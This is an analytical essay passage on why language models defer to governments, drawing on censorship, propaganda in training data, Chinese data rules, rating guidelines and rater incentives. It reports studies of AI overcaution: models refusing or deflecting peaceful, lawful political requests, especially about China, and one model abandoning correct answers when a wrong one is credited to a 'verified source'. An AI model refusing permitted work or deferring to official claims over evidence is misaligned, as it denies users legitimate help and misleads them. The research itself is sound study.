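One condition is that the institution must produce enough text on the subject to influence the model. China's government does so for its own politics. The speed of the change in Llama suggests that a small amount may be enough when a model has been trained on little other text in the language.

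Another factor is consistent phrasing, because a model learns a sentence more easily from a thousand near-identical copies than from a thousand different paraphrases. Scripted articles repeat fixed formulas, which may be why they had more effect than unscripted ones. But scripted articles may also be more flattering, and the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of praise. Researchers could test this by rewriting the scripted articles in varied language with the same claims and training another copy of the model on them.

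The last condition is that the language is scarce in the training text and spoken mainly in one country, so that few outside writers dilute the government's version. About 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China. The 37-country study can't show that being concentrated in one country matters, because it left out languages shared more evenly between countries. Of the team's tests, only a separate study of vaccine schedules compares languages that are more and less concentrated in one country.

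Neither the paper nor the later article claims that governments set out to influence the models. Good Authority reports no evidence of past attempts, though the team expects them in future. A government that publishes large amounts of uniform text in its own language to persuade its citizens could influence the models without intending to.

The same conditions predict a much weaker effect in English. Most corpora contain more English than any other language, people in many countries write it, and no government supplies most of the English commentary on its own conduct. State media can therefore explain little about why models asked in English prefer an invented civil registry to a newspaper.

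## What does a model learn from text that censors have already cut?

Governments that publish their own version of events often also delete other people's. A model trained on the remaining text can favour the official version even if officials wrote none of that text.

Suppose people post 100 comments about a minister, 50 favourable and 50 critical, and censors delete 40 of the critical ones. Of the 60 comments that remain, 50 are favourable, so the favourable share has risen from 50% to 83%. A model that learned about the minister only from these comments would continue a sentence about him with praise about five times in six. In general:

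favourable share = f / (f + c × (1 − d))

Here f and c are the numbers of favourable and critical comments before any deletion, and d is the fraction of critical comments that censors delete. The government would have to add 200 favourable comments to the original 100 to make 83% of them favourable through propaganda alone. Deleting 40 critical comments takes much less work, but it leaves the model with 60 comments on the subject instead of 300, so text from elsewhere should change the model's answers more easily.

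*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that even very harsh criticism of the government can stay up, while posts that could help people organise are removed. Such censorship may not much raise the share of text that favours the government, but it removes protests from the record, so a model trained on that record would know little about them. Many people also censor themselves, which has the same effect on the proportions but leaves no deleted posts for researchers to count.

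### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, and most mainland readers use Baidu Baike instead. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register under their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. It has no page on the "June 4th Incident" of 1989, and when Yang and Roberts tried to create a similar page, the site returned an error.

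The block also weakened Chinese Wikipedia, the uncensored alternative. An earlier block, in 2005, reduced contributions even from editors outside China, who had lost much of their audience. By 2019, Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia, which makes Baidu Baike attractive to developers who want a lot of text.

Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained separately on the two encyclopedias with the same algorithm. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case), and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers scored each word like this:

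association = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

They then subtracted the average Wikipedia score for a group of related words from the Baidu Baike score and divided by the standard deviation. A negative result means Baidu Baike treats the subject less favourably than Wikipedia does. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. One list of positive and negative words, such as "stability" and "chaos", came from Communist Party propaganda themes. The other came from a general dictionary of praise and criticism.

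| Subject | Propaganda word list | General word list |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06* |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27* | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09* |
| Surveillance | 0.09* | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50* |

Asterisks mark results that don't significantly support the researchers' predictions. Most of the other results show medium or large differences, and comparing Wikipedia with the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, gave differences of similar size.

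In the last row, dissidents come out slightly better on the general list with Baidu Baike than with Wikipedia, though both numbers should be negative if Baidu Baike's text were hostile to them. Yang and Roberts think that Baidu Baike has too little text about dissidents to form strong associations. Of the 18 people on their list, 12 had more links from other pages on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Deletion can therefore leave a model with few associations for a person, rather than negative ones.

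The researchers also tested whether the difference matters in use. They trained three kinds of classifier to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same hand-labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. Accuracy was similar with either set of embeddings (82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best classifier), but the classifiers made different mistakes. Those using Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. One headline expressed the hope that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and a classifier using Wikipedia's embeddings labelled it positive, but the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this bias. The difference in ratings of headlines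 about freedom was about a third as large in the most accurate classifier as in the simplest one, so better models may depend less on such associations.

Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of censorship. The two encyclopedias have different editors. The rule that sensitive pages must cite government media also adds official text as well as keeping other text out, and the embeddings reflect both effects.

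### Models built in free countries

Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that censorship and propaganda make a country's text more uniform, and that this can influence AI developed in democracies, because developers there use the same text. Uncensored text from democracies is also useful for building AI that censors.

Some evidence for the second half of the argument comes from an experiment by Eddie Yang, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Using Chinese data, he found that AI censored less accurately when earlier censorship and repression had been heavier. The drop in accuracy was larger during crises, and more data did not easily fix it. This is a problem for censors, because they need examples of forbidden speech to train a system that recognises it. The finding also supports the simpler point that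 a model learns less about a subject when censors have removed text about it.

The evidence for the first half is weaker. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang reports that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked why he was a great leader in Chinese than when asked in English. But the difference could equally come from state-written text present in the corpus, which Waight and colleagues showed can shift a model's answers.

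### The same question in two scripts

People in mainland China mostly write Chinese in simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. A researcher can therefore ask a model the same question in both scripts, without translating it, and see whether the script of the more heavily censored region produces different answers.

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked each model to "tell me about" 582 keywords censored on the Chinese internet, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, plus 491 ordinary nouns as a control. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified characters mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its answer in traditional characters described mass detention and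 genocide.

The overall results are less clear than this example. The researchers looked for more neutral answers in simplified characters, for answers that a classifier judged more similar to censored text, and for weaker links between the subjects and opinionated adjectives. Across seven models and three measures, 11 of the 21 comparisons showed a significant difference in the predicted direction. In five of those 11, however, the ordinary nouns also differed significantly, which censorship is unlikely to explain. Testing whether the gap was larger for sensitive subjects than for ordinary nouns would be more informative.

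The researchers' fourth measure was refusals, and they counted a significant difference in either direction as evidence of censorship. In total, the models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times) than in simplified ones (7,850), which isn't what one would expect if censored text made models more likely to refuse. The classifier's examples of "censored" text came from Baidu Baike, so it can't distinguish answers that omit what censors delete from answers that repeat what officials write.

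The amount of text in each script also matters, and Taiwanese text can be missing from a corpus for reasons other than censorship. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) tested non-political terms that differ between the mainland and Taiwan. Most models gave the right regional term more often in simplified characters, probably in part because their training data contains too few Taiwanese terms. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models did worse on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese than in English. It attributes this to Chinese censorship, but also to the mainland's far larger population and Taiwan's strict copyright law, which can make it a crime to train on local writing without permission.

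### China's rules on training data

Training text for models built in China is cut again, because the law requires developers to screen what the country's websites have already censored. The basic rules are the Interim Measures of 2023, which apply to generative AI services offered to the public. The Measures require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They also make companies responsible for the lawfulness of their training data. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

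The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out how companies must screen training text. This national standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collecting text, the company must sample it and apply the same limit. Finally, it must filter all the remaining text, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

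The 5% limit can remove far more text than the rules forbid. If a news site has 10,000 articles and 600 of them break the rules, the company loses all 10,000, including the 9,400 that follow the rules. If only 400 break the rules, the site passes and the filter removes just those 400. Foreign news outlets that often criticise the Chinese government seem especially likely to exceed the limit. The standard allows foreign text, including text from Taiwan and Hong Kong, but companies must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. The standard sets a test for sources and does not list approved corpora.

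A companion standard covers only training data. The public draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), requires companies to record the web address of each page they use and to search the text for 29 categories of risk, starting with violations of socialist core values. It also sets requirements for the keyword library and classifiers used in the search. The final version took effect on the same day as the main standard, according to Digital Policy Alert.

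It is unclear how closely companies follow these rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translations, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. But there is some sign that the rules affect training data. Pan and Xu quote a report on a 2025 enforcement campaign in which the regulator says that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for web crawling.

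### Refusals

The same standard also applies after pretraining. It suggests that companies keep a bank of risky test questions, use it to improve the model, and train the model further on examples labelled for safety. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. Chatbot services can also block questions or answers outside the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* examines this practice. A Chinese chatbot may therefore refuse a question for reasons unrelated to text missing from its training data.

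Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The ChatGLM version dated from before the Interim Measures took effect, so its lower rate fits the idea that regulation raised refusals. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the lower rate.

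Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as they should if missing Chinese text caused the refusals, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training text can't account for the whole gap. This argument works against blaming censorship of the Chinese web, which American developers also use, but less well against blaming the screening that Chinese companies do themselves, since that covers text in every language. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions. This is a better reason to doubt that missing text is the main cause, because a model that was simply worse at talking about China should have struggled with those questions too.

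Some wrong answers look like ignorance. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A model could make this error if censors had removed nearly everything about him from its training text, but training it to avoid the subject might also produce a false answer. Another model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist. This is much closer to deference, because the answer treats the lack of official confirmation as a reason for doubt.

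Liu and colleagues changed one detail of a request at a time, which makes their results easier to interpret. They wrote 216 political requests about 18 topics, such as pension reform and voter identification. Each request exists in a version set in China, one set in a foreign democracy and one set in invented towns, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. Half ask for help organising people, for instance for a petition or a strike, and half for help with research or writing that one person could do alone. All the activities are peaceful and lawful. These are the refusal rates in English:

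| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models (one from each country) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

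The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests for solitary work. Even when the aim was to support the government, organising people raised the refusal rate from 23.6% to 53.7%. Organising a community event with no political content raised it by only 8 percentage points. This resembles research on Chinese social media censorship, which found that the authorities worry more about collective action than about criticism. But the models were less tolerant of criticism than that research suggests, refusing 41.7% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

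Three of the four Chinese models agreed to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the purely critical ones as not organising anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because letting a forbidden answer through does the developers more harm than refusing a harmless request.

The models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by recommending official channels without openly refusing. The gap between China and foreign countries in outright refusals was about 42 points smaller in Chinese, and counting deflections as refusals explained only part of that difference. Whether a request involved organising people made about as much difference in Chinese as in English.

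### What missing text can explain

The invented towns can be used to test whether a lack of training text is enough to make a model refuse, although Liu and colleagues did not design them for this. No training text describes the politics of these places, so if a lack of text were enough, the refusal rate should have been highest there. It was close to the rate for foreign democracies and far below the rate for China. The models must have learned something about China in particular, whether from post-training or from existing training text, such as reports of protesters going to prison. The American models' 22.9% suggests that some of the effect doesn't require Chinese regulation. Liu and colleagues say that their design can't show which stage of training is responsible. They also counted blocks by a hosting platform's filter as refusals.

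Missing text is a better explanation for a model's ignorance and one-sided descriptions. The encyclopedia study supports both explanations, but in China the same government deletes criticism, supplies the official account and tells companies what their models may say. Comparing a censored source with an uncensored one therefore measures the combined effect of all three.

Researchers could separate the effects of deletion from those of propaganda by making two copies of an uncensored corpus. In the first, they would delete critical passages about a subject until 83% of the remaining passages about it were favourable, then fill the gap with text on other subjects. In the second, they would keep the criticism and replace unrelated text with enough praise to reach the same 83%. If only the proportion matters, models trained on the two copies should describe the subject equally favourably. If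 the amount of surviving criticism also matters, the second model should be better at giving the case against the subject when a user asks for it. None of the studies above trained models on the same corpus before and after deletion.

Developers outside China who want to correct the problem can remove state-written articles, but filtering can't restore what censors deleted or what people were afraid to write. They would have to get that material from somewhere else, such as writing by Chinese speakers abroad, translations, or Taiwanese websites whose owners agree to its use.

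## What do rating guidelines tell raters to reward?

Text that governments write or censor can explain part of how models describe China, but it explains little of why models prompted in English treat an invented registry as reliable. Developers may have asked for that behaviour in their rating guidelines. If even one sentence in the guidelines tells raters to treat "official" as a mark of quality, a model can learn to defer to official sources.

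Few rating guidelines are public. Three papers from 2022 included theirs, and journalists have since found others that a contractor left publicly accessible online. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, but these aren't quite rating guidelines. OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read, and it leaves out the details of how OpenAI trains models to comply. Anthropic's constitution is closer to a set of rating guidelines, because Claude models use it to rank possible answers when they produce training data.

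Three instructions matter most where governments are concerned: trust certain sources, don't take sides, and don't help with anything illegal or risky. The 2022 papers contain versions of all three. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues describe a Google chatbot in *LaMDA*, and Glaese, McAleese and colleagues describe DeepMind's Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. This is what they told raters, mostly in paraphrase:

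| Model | Sources | Taking sides | Illegal or risky content |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Avoid information of doubtful authenticity | Record whether an answer expresses an opinion or a moral judgement | Don't promote illegal activity |
| LaMDA | Avoid health claims from "non-official sources" and election claims that contradict "official government records" | Avoid "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement" | Don't promote dangerous activities or goods such as weapons |
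| Sparrow | Give only general medical facts, of the kind found on Wikipedia | Don't claim to have opinions or religious beliefs | Don't help the user break the law |

Each instruction would lead raters to prefer a different answer about the Iranian death toll. A rater told to trust official sources would prefer an answer that gives only the government's figure. One told to avoid taking sides would prefer both figures, with no view on which is closer to the truth, and one worried about risk would prefer no figure. All three answers leave out that the official count is probably too low.

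### Trust these sources

LaMDA's guidelines come closest to requiring raters to defer to official records. For example, after Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with about 51% of the vote but didn't publish the detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which gave its candidate about 67%. An answer based on the tally sheets contradicts official records, so a rater who applied LaMDA's rule literally would have to mark it as unsafe. Google presumably had other cases in mind, such as false claims about American voting procedures, where official records are usually right.

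The rule on health claims has a similar weakness. A hospital doctor who reports that a ministry is hiding cholera deaths is a non-official source contradicting an official one. LaMDA's raters also had to mark down answers that contradict well-established expert consensus, and the two rules conflict when experts disagree with ministries, as they sometimes do.

A strict rule like this could have a large effect on the questions it covers. Suppose raters would otherwise choose the official and unofficial versions equally often, and the rule makes them choose the official one nine times in ten. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With β = 1, a model that initially gave the two versions equal probability would end up giving the official one 90% of the time. Whether the preference would spread from elections and health to topics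 such as police shootings depends on how the reward model generalises.

More recent evidence comes from an 83-page guide for workers at Surge AI, a company that hires people to write and rate training examples and whose clients include OpenAI and Google. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reports that Surge left the guide in a Google document that anyone with the link could open. As a general rule, the guide stresses professional expertise and consensus in science and medicine. That favours experts rather than officials, though the two overlap in bodies such as health agencies. Under the guide, the chatbot must never give medical advice and should tell the user to consult a healthcare professional.

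Surge also left a spreadsheet of websites publicly accessible, and Business Insider found it. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a list of more than 120 sites that workers could use when they wrote prompts and answers for Anthropic's Claude. The permitted sites included Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Surge told workers to avoid more than 50 others, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Reddit. Anthropic told Business Insider that it was unaware of the list, which Surge had reportedly drawn up on its own.

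Copyright explains the barred sites better than a preference for institutions over journalism does. Tom's Guide considers licensing or copyright the most likely reason and points to Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic over its data. A preference for institutions would not explain why the list also barred Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley, or why it allowed Bloomberg, which reports critically on governments.

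The result could still favour official bodies. A worker could draw on the NIH's account of a failed drug trial but not on the New York Times's investigation of it. Legal caution would then have the same effect on example answers as on openly licensed corpora.

OpenAI's later wording avoids LaMDA's mistake. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec defined reliable sources as outlets or experts with a track record of fairness and accuracy, which would exclude a ministry that often lies. They also called for the model to give each view attention in proportion to its support. Anthropic's constitution goes further, calling for Claude to follow the evidence even when it contradicts official bodies. But raters have to know a source's record to apply either rule, and those who don't may rely on its official status instead.

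### Don't take sides

OpenAI has asked for neutrality since the early days of ChatGPT, but its idea of neutrality has changed. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported on guidelines that OpenAI had just made public. On touchy subjects such as racism, ChatGPT was supposed to offer other people's viewpoints and not judge any group as good or bad. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* lists the defaults in the first Model Spec, a 2024 draft, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one of the draft's examples, the model tells a user who believes the Earth is flat what the scientific consensus is. When the user insists, the model replies that it isn't there to persuade anyone.

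By February 2025 OpenAI was putting more weight on giving an answer. In an announcement reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), it encouraged "thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions" that don't promote an agenda. It added that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the guidance around five values. It removed most of its detailed advice on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer defaults, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The model shouldn't infer that someone wants a particular viewpoint because it thinks they would like to hear it.

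*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a new example about deference to government agencies. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far judges should accept an agency's reading of the law. In the good answer, the model reports that supporters see the decision as a check on agency power, while critics think it weakens expert regulation. In the bad answer, it criticises the court's conservative majority for making it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

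This is an easy case for neutrality, because well-informed lawyers disagree about the decision. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. A difficult case would be one where a government denies something that most of the evidence supports.

Treating two sides equally helps whichever has the weaker evidence. If a statistics office has a good figure and a blogger has a bad one, equal treatment makes the blogger's figure look more reliable than it is. Governments benefit from equal treatment mostly in disputes about their own conduct, where they have a motive to mislead and often control access to the evidence, as Iran's government did when it cut off the internet. They also benefit if raters think official terms are neutral. Russia's government called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military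 operation", and a rater who had heard that phrase every day might think the word "invasion" is biased.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says Claude should normally keep its opinions to itself where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic gives the ethics of abortion as an example. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the answer plainly even if some people won't like it. Anthropic adds that none of this permits "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths". On this wording, a rater should prefer the answer that gives both Iranian figures and then explains why the higher one is more credible.

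Someone still has to decide when the evidence is clear. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on the instructions that Elon Musk's company xAI gave its "tutors", the workers who train its Grok chatbot. xAI penalised false balance, which means giving every side equal room even when the evidence clearly favours one. It also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Penalising false balance discourages answers that stay neutral about a weak official claim, but it also lets a company decide which questions are settled. If the company's leaders agree with the current government, its raters could mark down fair criticism of that government as false balance.

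### Don't help with anything illegal or risky

Governments write the laws, so a rule against helping people break them gives every government some influence over a model's answers. Sparrow's rule makes no exception for unjust laws. Many countries ban marching without a permit, and Thailand bans mocking the king. Futurism, in its article on the Surge guide, calls "illegal" a vague standard because laws vary between countries.

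InstructGPT's definition of harm included harm to "institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing". OpenAI probably meant things like hospitals and water supplies, but a cautious rater could also count a scathing essay about a central bank or a supreme court as harmful under this definition.

Surge's guide separates describing an illegal act from helping with it. If a user asks how to break into an office building, the chatbot should refuse. If the user asks how people break into office buildings, it can explain in general terms that they avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. Under the same distinction, a model could explain how dissidents organise a banned protest but not help anyone organise one. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern of refusals in Chinese models.

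The guide also discouraged caution. Its introduction told workers that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before. It warned those who kept marking acceptable answers as unsafe that "you may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Surge presumably wrote this because it thought some raters were stricter than the rules required.

It is unclear how much the guide mattered. Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". But Surge had last updated it in July 2024, a year before Inc. found it, and its introduction is addressed to people rating answers. So raters probably used it, though not necessarily on a model that any client sold.

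OpenAI's strictest rules forbid violating applicable laws. thezvi notes that the October 2026 version puts more emphasis on this and less on preventing physical harm. The effect of this rule depends largely on whose laws apply. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promised that adapting ChatGPT to a country would never override its firmer principles, except where legal compliance is involved. It also committed to being open about significant changes due to local laws, especially those that could affect fundamental human rights. A government could therefore try to make ChatGPT more favourable to it by passing a law, but OpenAI should at least tell the public that the law had changed the model's behaviour.

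The October 2025 version also lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals. This isn't an instruction to the model, but OpenAI wants these goals to help settle cases where the Spec is ambiguous. A request to ridicule a powerful politician could easily be such a case, and concern for the company's reputation would then favour a vaguer answer, whatever the facts about the politician.

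Both companies also forbid their models to help governments abuse power. OpenAI's red lines cover persecution, mass surveillance and the use of its models to erode participation in civic life, and they did not change in the October 2026 revision. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, to concentrate power illegitimately, for example by persecuting dissidents or journalists. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those in power gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

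These rules restrict what a model may do for powerful people, but they do less to help someone who wants to criticise those people. A model that refuses to write a flyer against a president hasn't helped the president persecute anyone, so the refusal doesn't clearly break any of these rules. Anthropic partly addresses this by treating unnecessary refusals as harmful rather than safe. A rater who followed this would mark down evasive answers about a president as well as dishonest ones.

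### Pressure from governments

China's government regulates training and answers directly through its national standard, while the United States has used its purchasing power. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful, which includes prioritising historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

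Most of this wording would discourage deference if agencies applied it evenly, because a truthful model has to admit when an official figure is doubtful. But the order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, so it takes a side in an American political dispute while requiring models to be neutral. A developer that wanted to keep its federal customers might tell raters to be wary of answers on that subject that the administration would dislike. The company would be obeying the administration, but a model trained on the ratings could learn to defer to official positions.

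In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable use policies and descriptions of the model. Agencies also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Vendors don't have to hand over the model's weights. The rules cover only what the government buys, but a company may find it easier to write one set of guidelines for all its customers.

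The order came after OpenAI's 2024 draft, which already made objectivity the default, and after xAI's instructions to tutors, which were in use by February 2025. It may have influenced later revisions, although companies rarely explain why they changed a particular sentence. OpenAI has also promised never to use the hidden instructions it gives ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. If it keeps that promise, an official who wanted slanted answers would have to get them another way, such as through training.

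India's government put pressure on Google over one of its chatbot's answers. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Narendra Modi, the prime minister, was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, publicly accused Google of breaking India's technology rules and criminal law. Google responded that it had worked quickly to address the problem, and that Gemini might not always be reliable on current events and politics. In March the technology ministry advised companies to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models in India, but dropped that requirement two weeks later.

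After the dispute, Gemini avoided the question about Modi rather than defending him. It responded that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. Google also stopped Gemini from answering questions about India's coming election, but Google had announced plans to restrict election questions in December 2023, before the dispute began.

The user who posted Gemini's answer had a reasonable complaint too, because Gemini had been much more guarded when asked the same thing about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A company can respond to such a complaint by making its model answer frankly about every leader or vaguely about all of them, and vague answers are less likely to draw complaints from government ministers.

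### What wording can prove

A company's published wording is fairly good evidence of what it wants, or at least of what it is willing to promise, but weak evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI usually aims to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, so some of the gap is deliberate. The company also says that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Spec.

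The Oversight Board's results show how wide the gap can be. The 2025 Spec allowed political persuasion addressed to a general audience and banned it only when it was aimed at manipulating particular people or groups. A protest flyer or a rude limerick about a leader should therefore have been acceptable in most cases, yet GPT-5.2 refused or evaded almost a quarter of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of them for restrictive countries than for permissive ones, a difference that Anthropic's constitution gives no reason to want. (Anthropic released that model before it published the 2026 constitution, so newer Claude models may do better.)

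Raters also have to interpret the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though OpenAI had screened them and given them the same instructions. That leaves a lot of room for ratings to reflect a rater's own views, or the fear of getting into trouble over a risky choice.

Researchers could measure the effect of a phrase by asking two groups of raters to compare the same pairs of answers, using guidelines that differ only in that phrase. One group would read that good answers rely on "official sources", and the other that they rely on "sources with a good record of accuracy". Some of the pairs should concern events where the official account turned out to be false, since raters following either phrase would choose much the same answer when the account is true. If both groups made the same choices, the wording would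 probably matter less than what the raters already believed.

Until someone runs such a test, guidelines are more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. For example, GPT-5.4 tends to give up correct trivia answers when a note credits a wrong one to a "verified source". OpenAI doesn't ask for this in its published rules, and the behaviour conflicts with its 2025 definition of a reliable source, because a source that gives wrong answers to trivia questions has a poor record. The behaviour must have another cause, perhaps training text, unpublished OpenAI guidelines, or raters who gave the word "verified" more weight than their instructions required.

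## Do raters choose the safer answer to protect themselves?

Raters may choose a cautious answer because someone is checking their work, even when they don't think it is better and their guidelines don't favour it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as two standard criteria for screening raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) asks whether a rater who gives too many unexpected answers should be removed. It finds that developers handle such questions very differently and often don't explain their choices.

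Suppose a rater compares two answers about a police shooting. The cautious one says the investigation is continuing, and the bolder one says that video contradicts the police account. She thinks the bolder answer is better, but guesses that 55% of raters will choose the cautious one. If the company compares her choice with one other rater's, she expects a 55% chance of matching if she chooses the cautious answer and 45% if she chooses the bolder one. If she could lose work over a mismatch, it is in her interest to choose the cautious answer.

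When everyone rates sincerely, the 55–45 split gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, under the Bradley-Terry rule. If enough people reason as she does to produce a 90–10 split, the gap is 2.20. The last two columns below show how often a model would then give the cautious answer, if it started with equal probabilities for both:

| Raters who vote against their own preference for the bolder answer | Recorded split | Reward gap | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 5 |
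|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55–45 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| One in five | 64–36 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Seven in nine | 90–10 | 2.20 | 0.90 | Over 0.99 |

A 90–10 split requires most of the people who prefer the bolder answer to vote against their own judgement, which seems unlikely. It is easier to believe that one in five of them would, and that would still nearly triple the gap. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people also produce ratings when they have no real preference. A rater who knows nothing about the shooting, for example, could choose the safer answer without going against their own judgement.

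The weak point of the argument is that agreement checks reward whichever answer raters expect each other to choose. If our rater had guessed that 55% would choose the bolder answer, the same reasoning would have pushed the split towards 90–10 in favour of that answer. So the argument depends on raters having a separate reason to expect caution. One plausible reason is that a company is more likely to complain when a rater approves a harmful answer than when the rater marks down a harmless one.

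### How companies select and check raters

Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates ranked model answers and flagged "sensitive" text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political content. OpenAI compared their choices with its researchers' and looked for roughly 75% agreement on both tasks. This screening could make ratings more cautious without anyone acting strategically, because a candidate who didn't consider politics sensitive was less likely to be hired.

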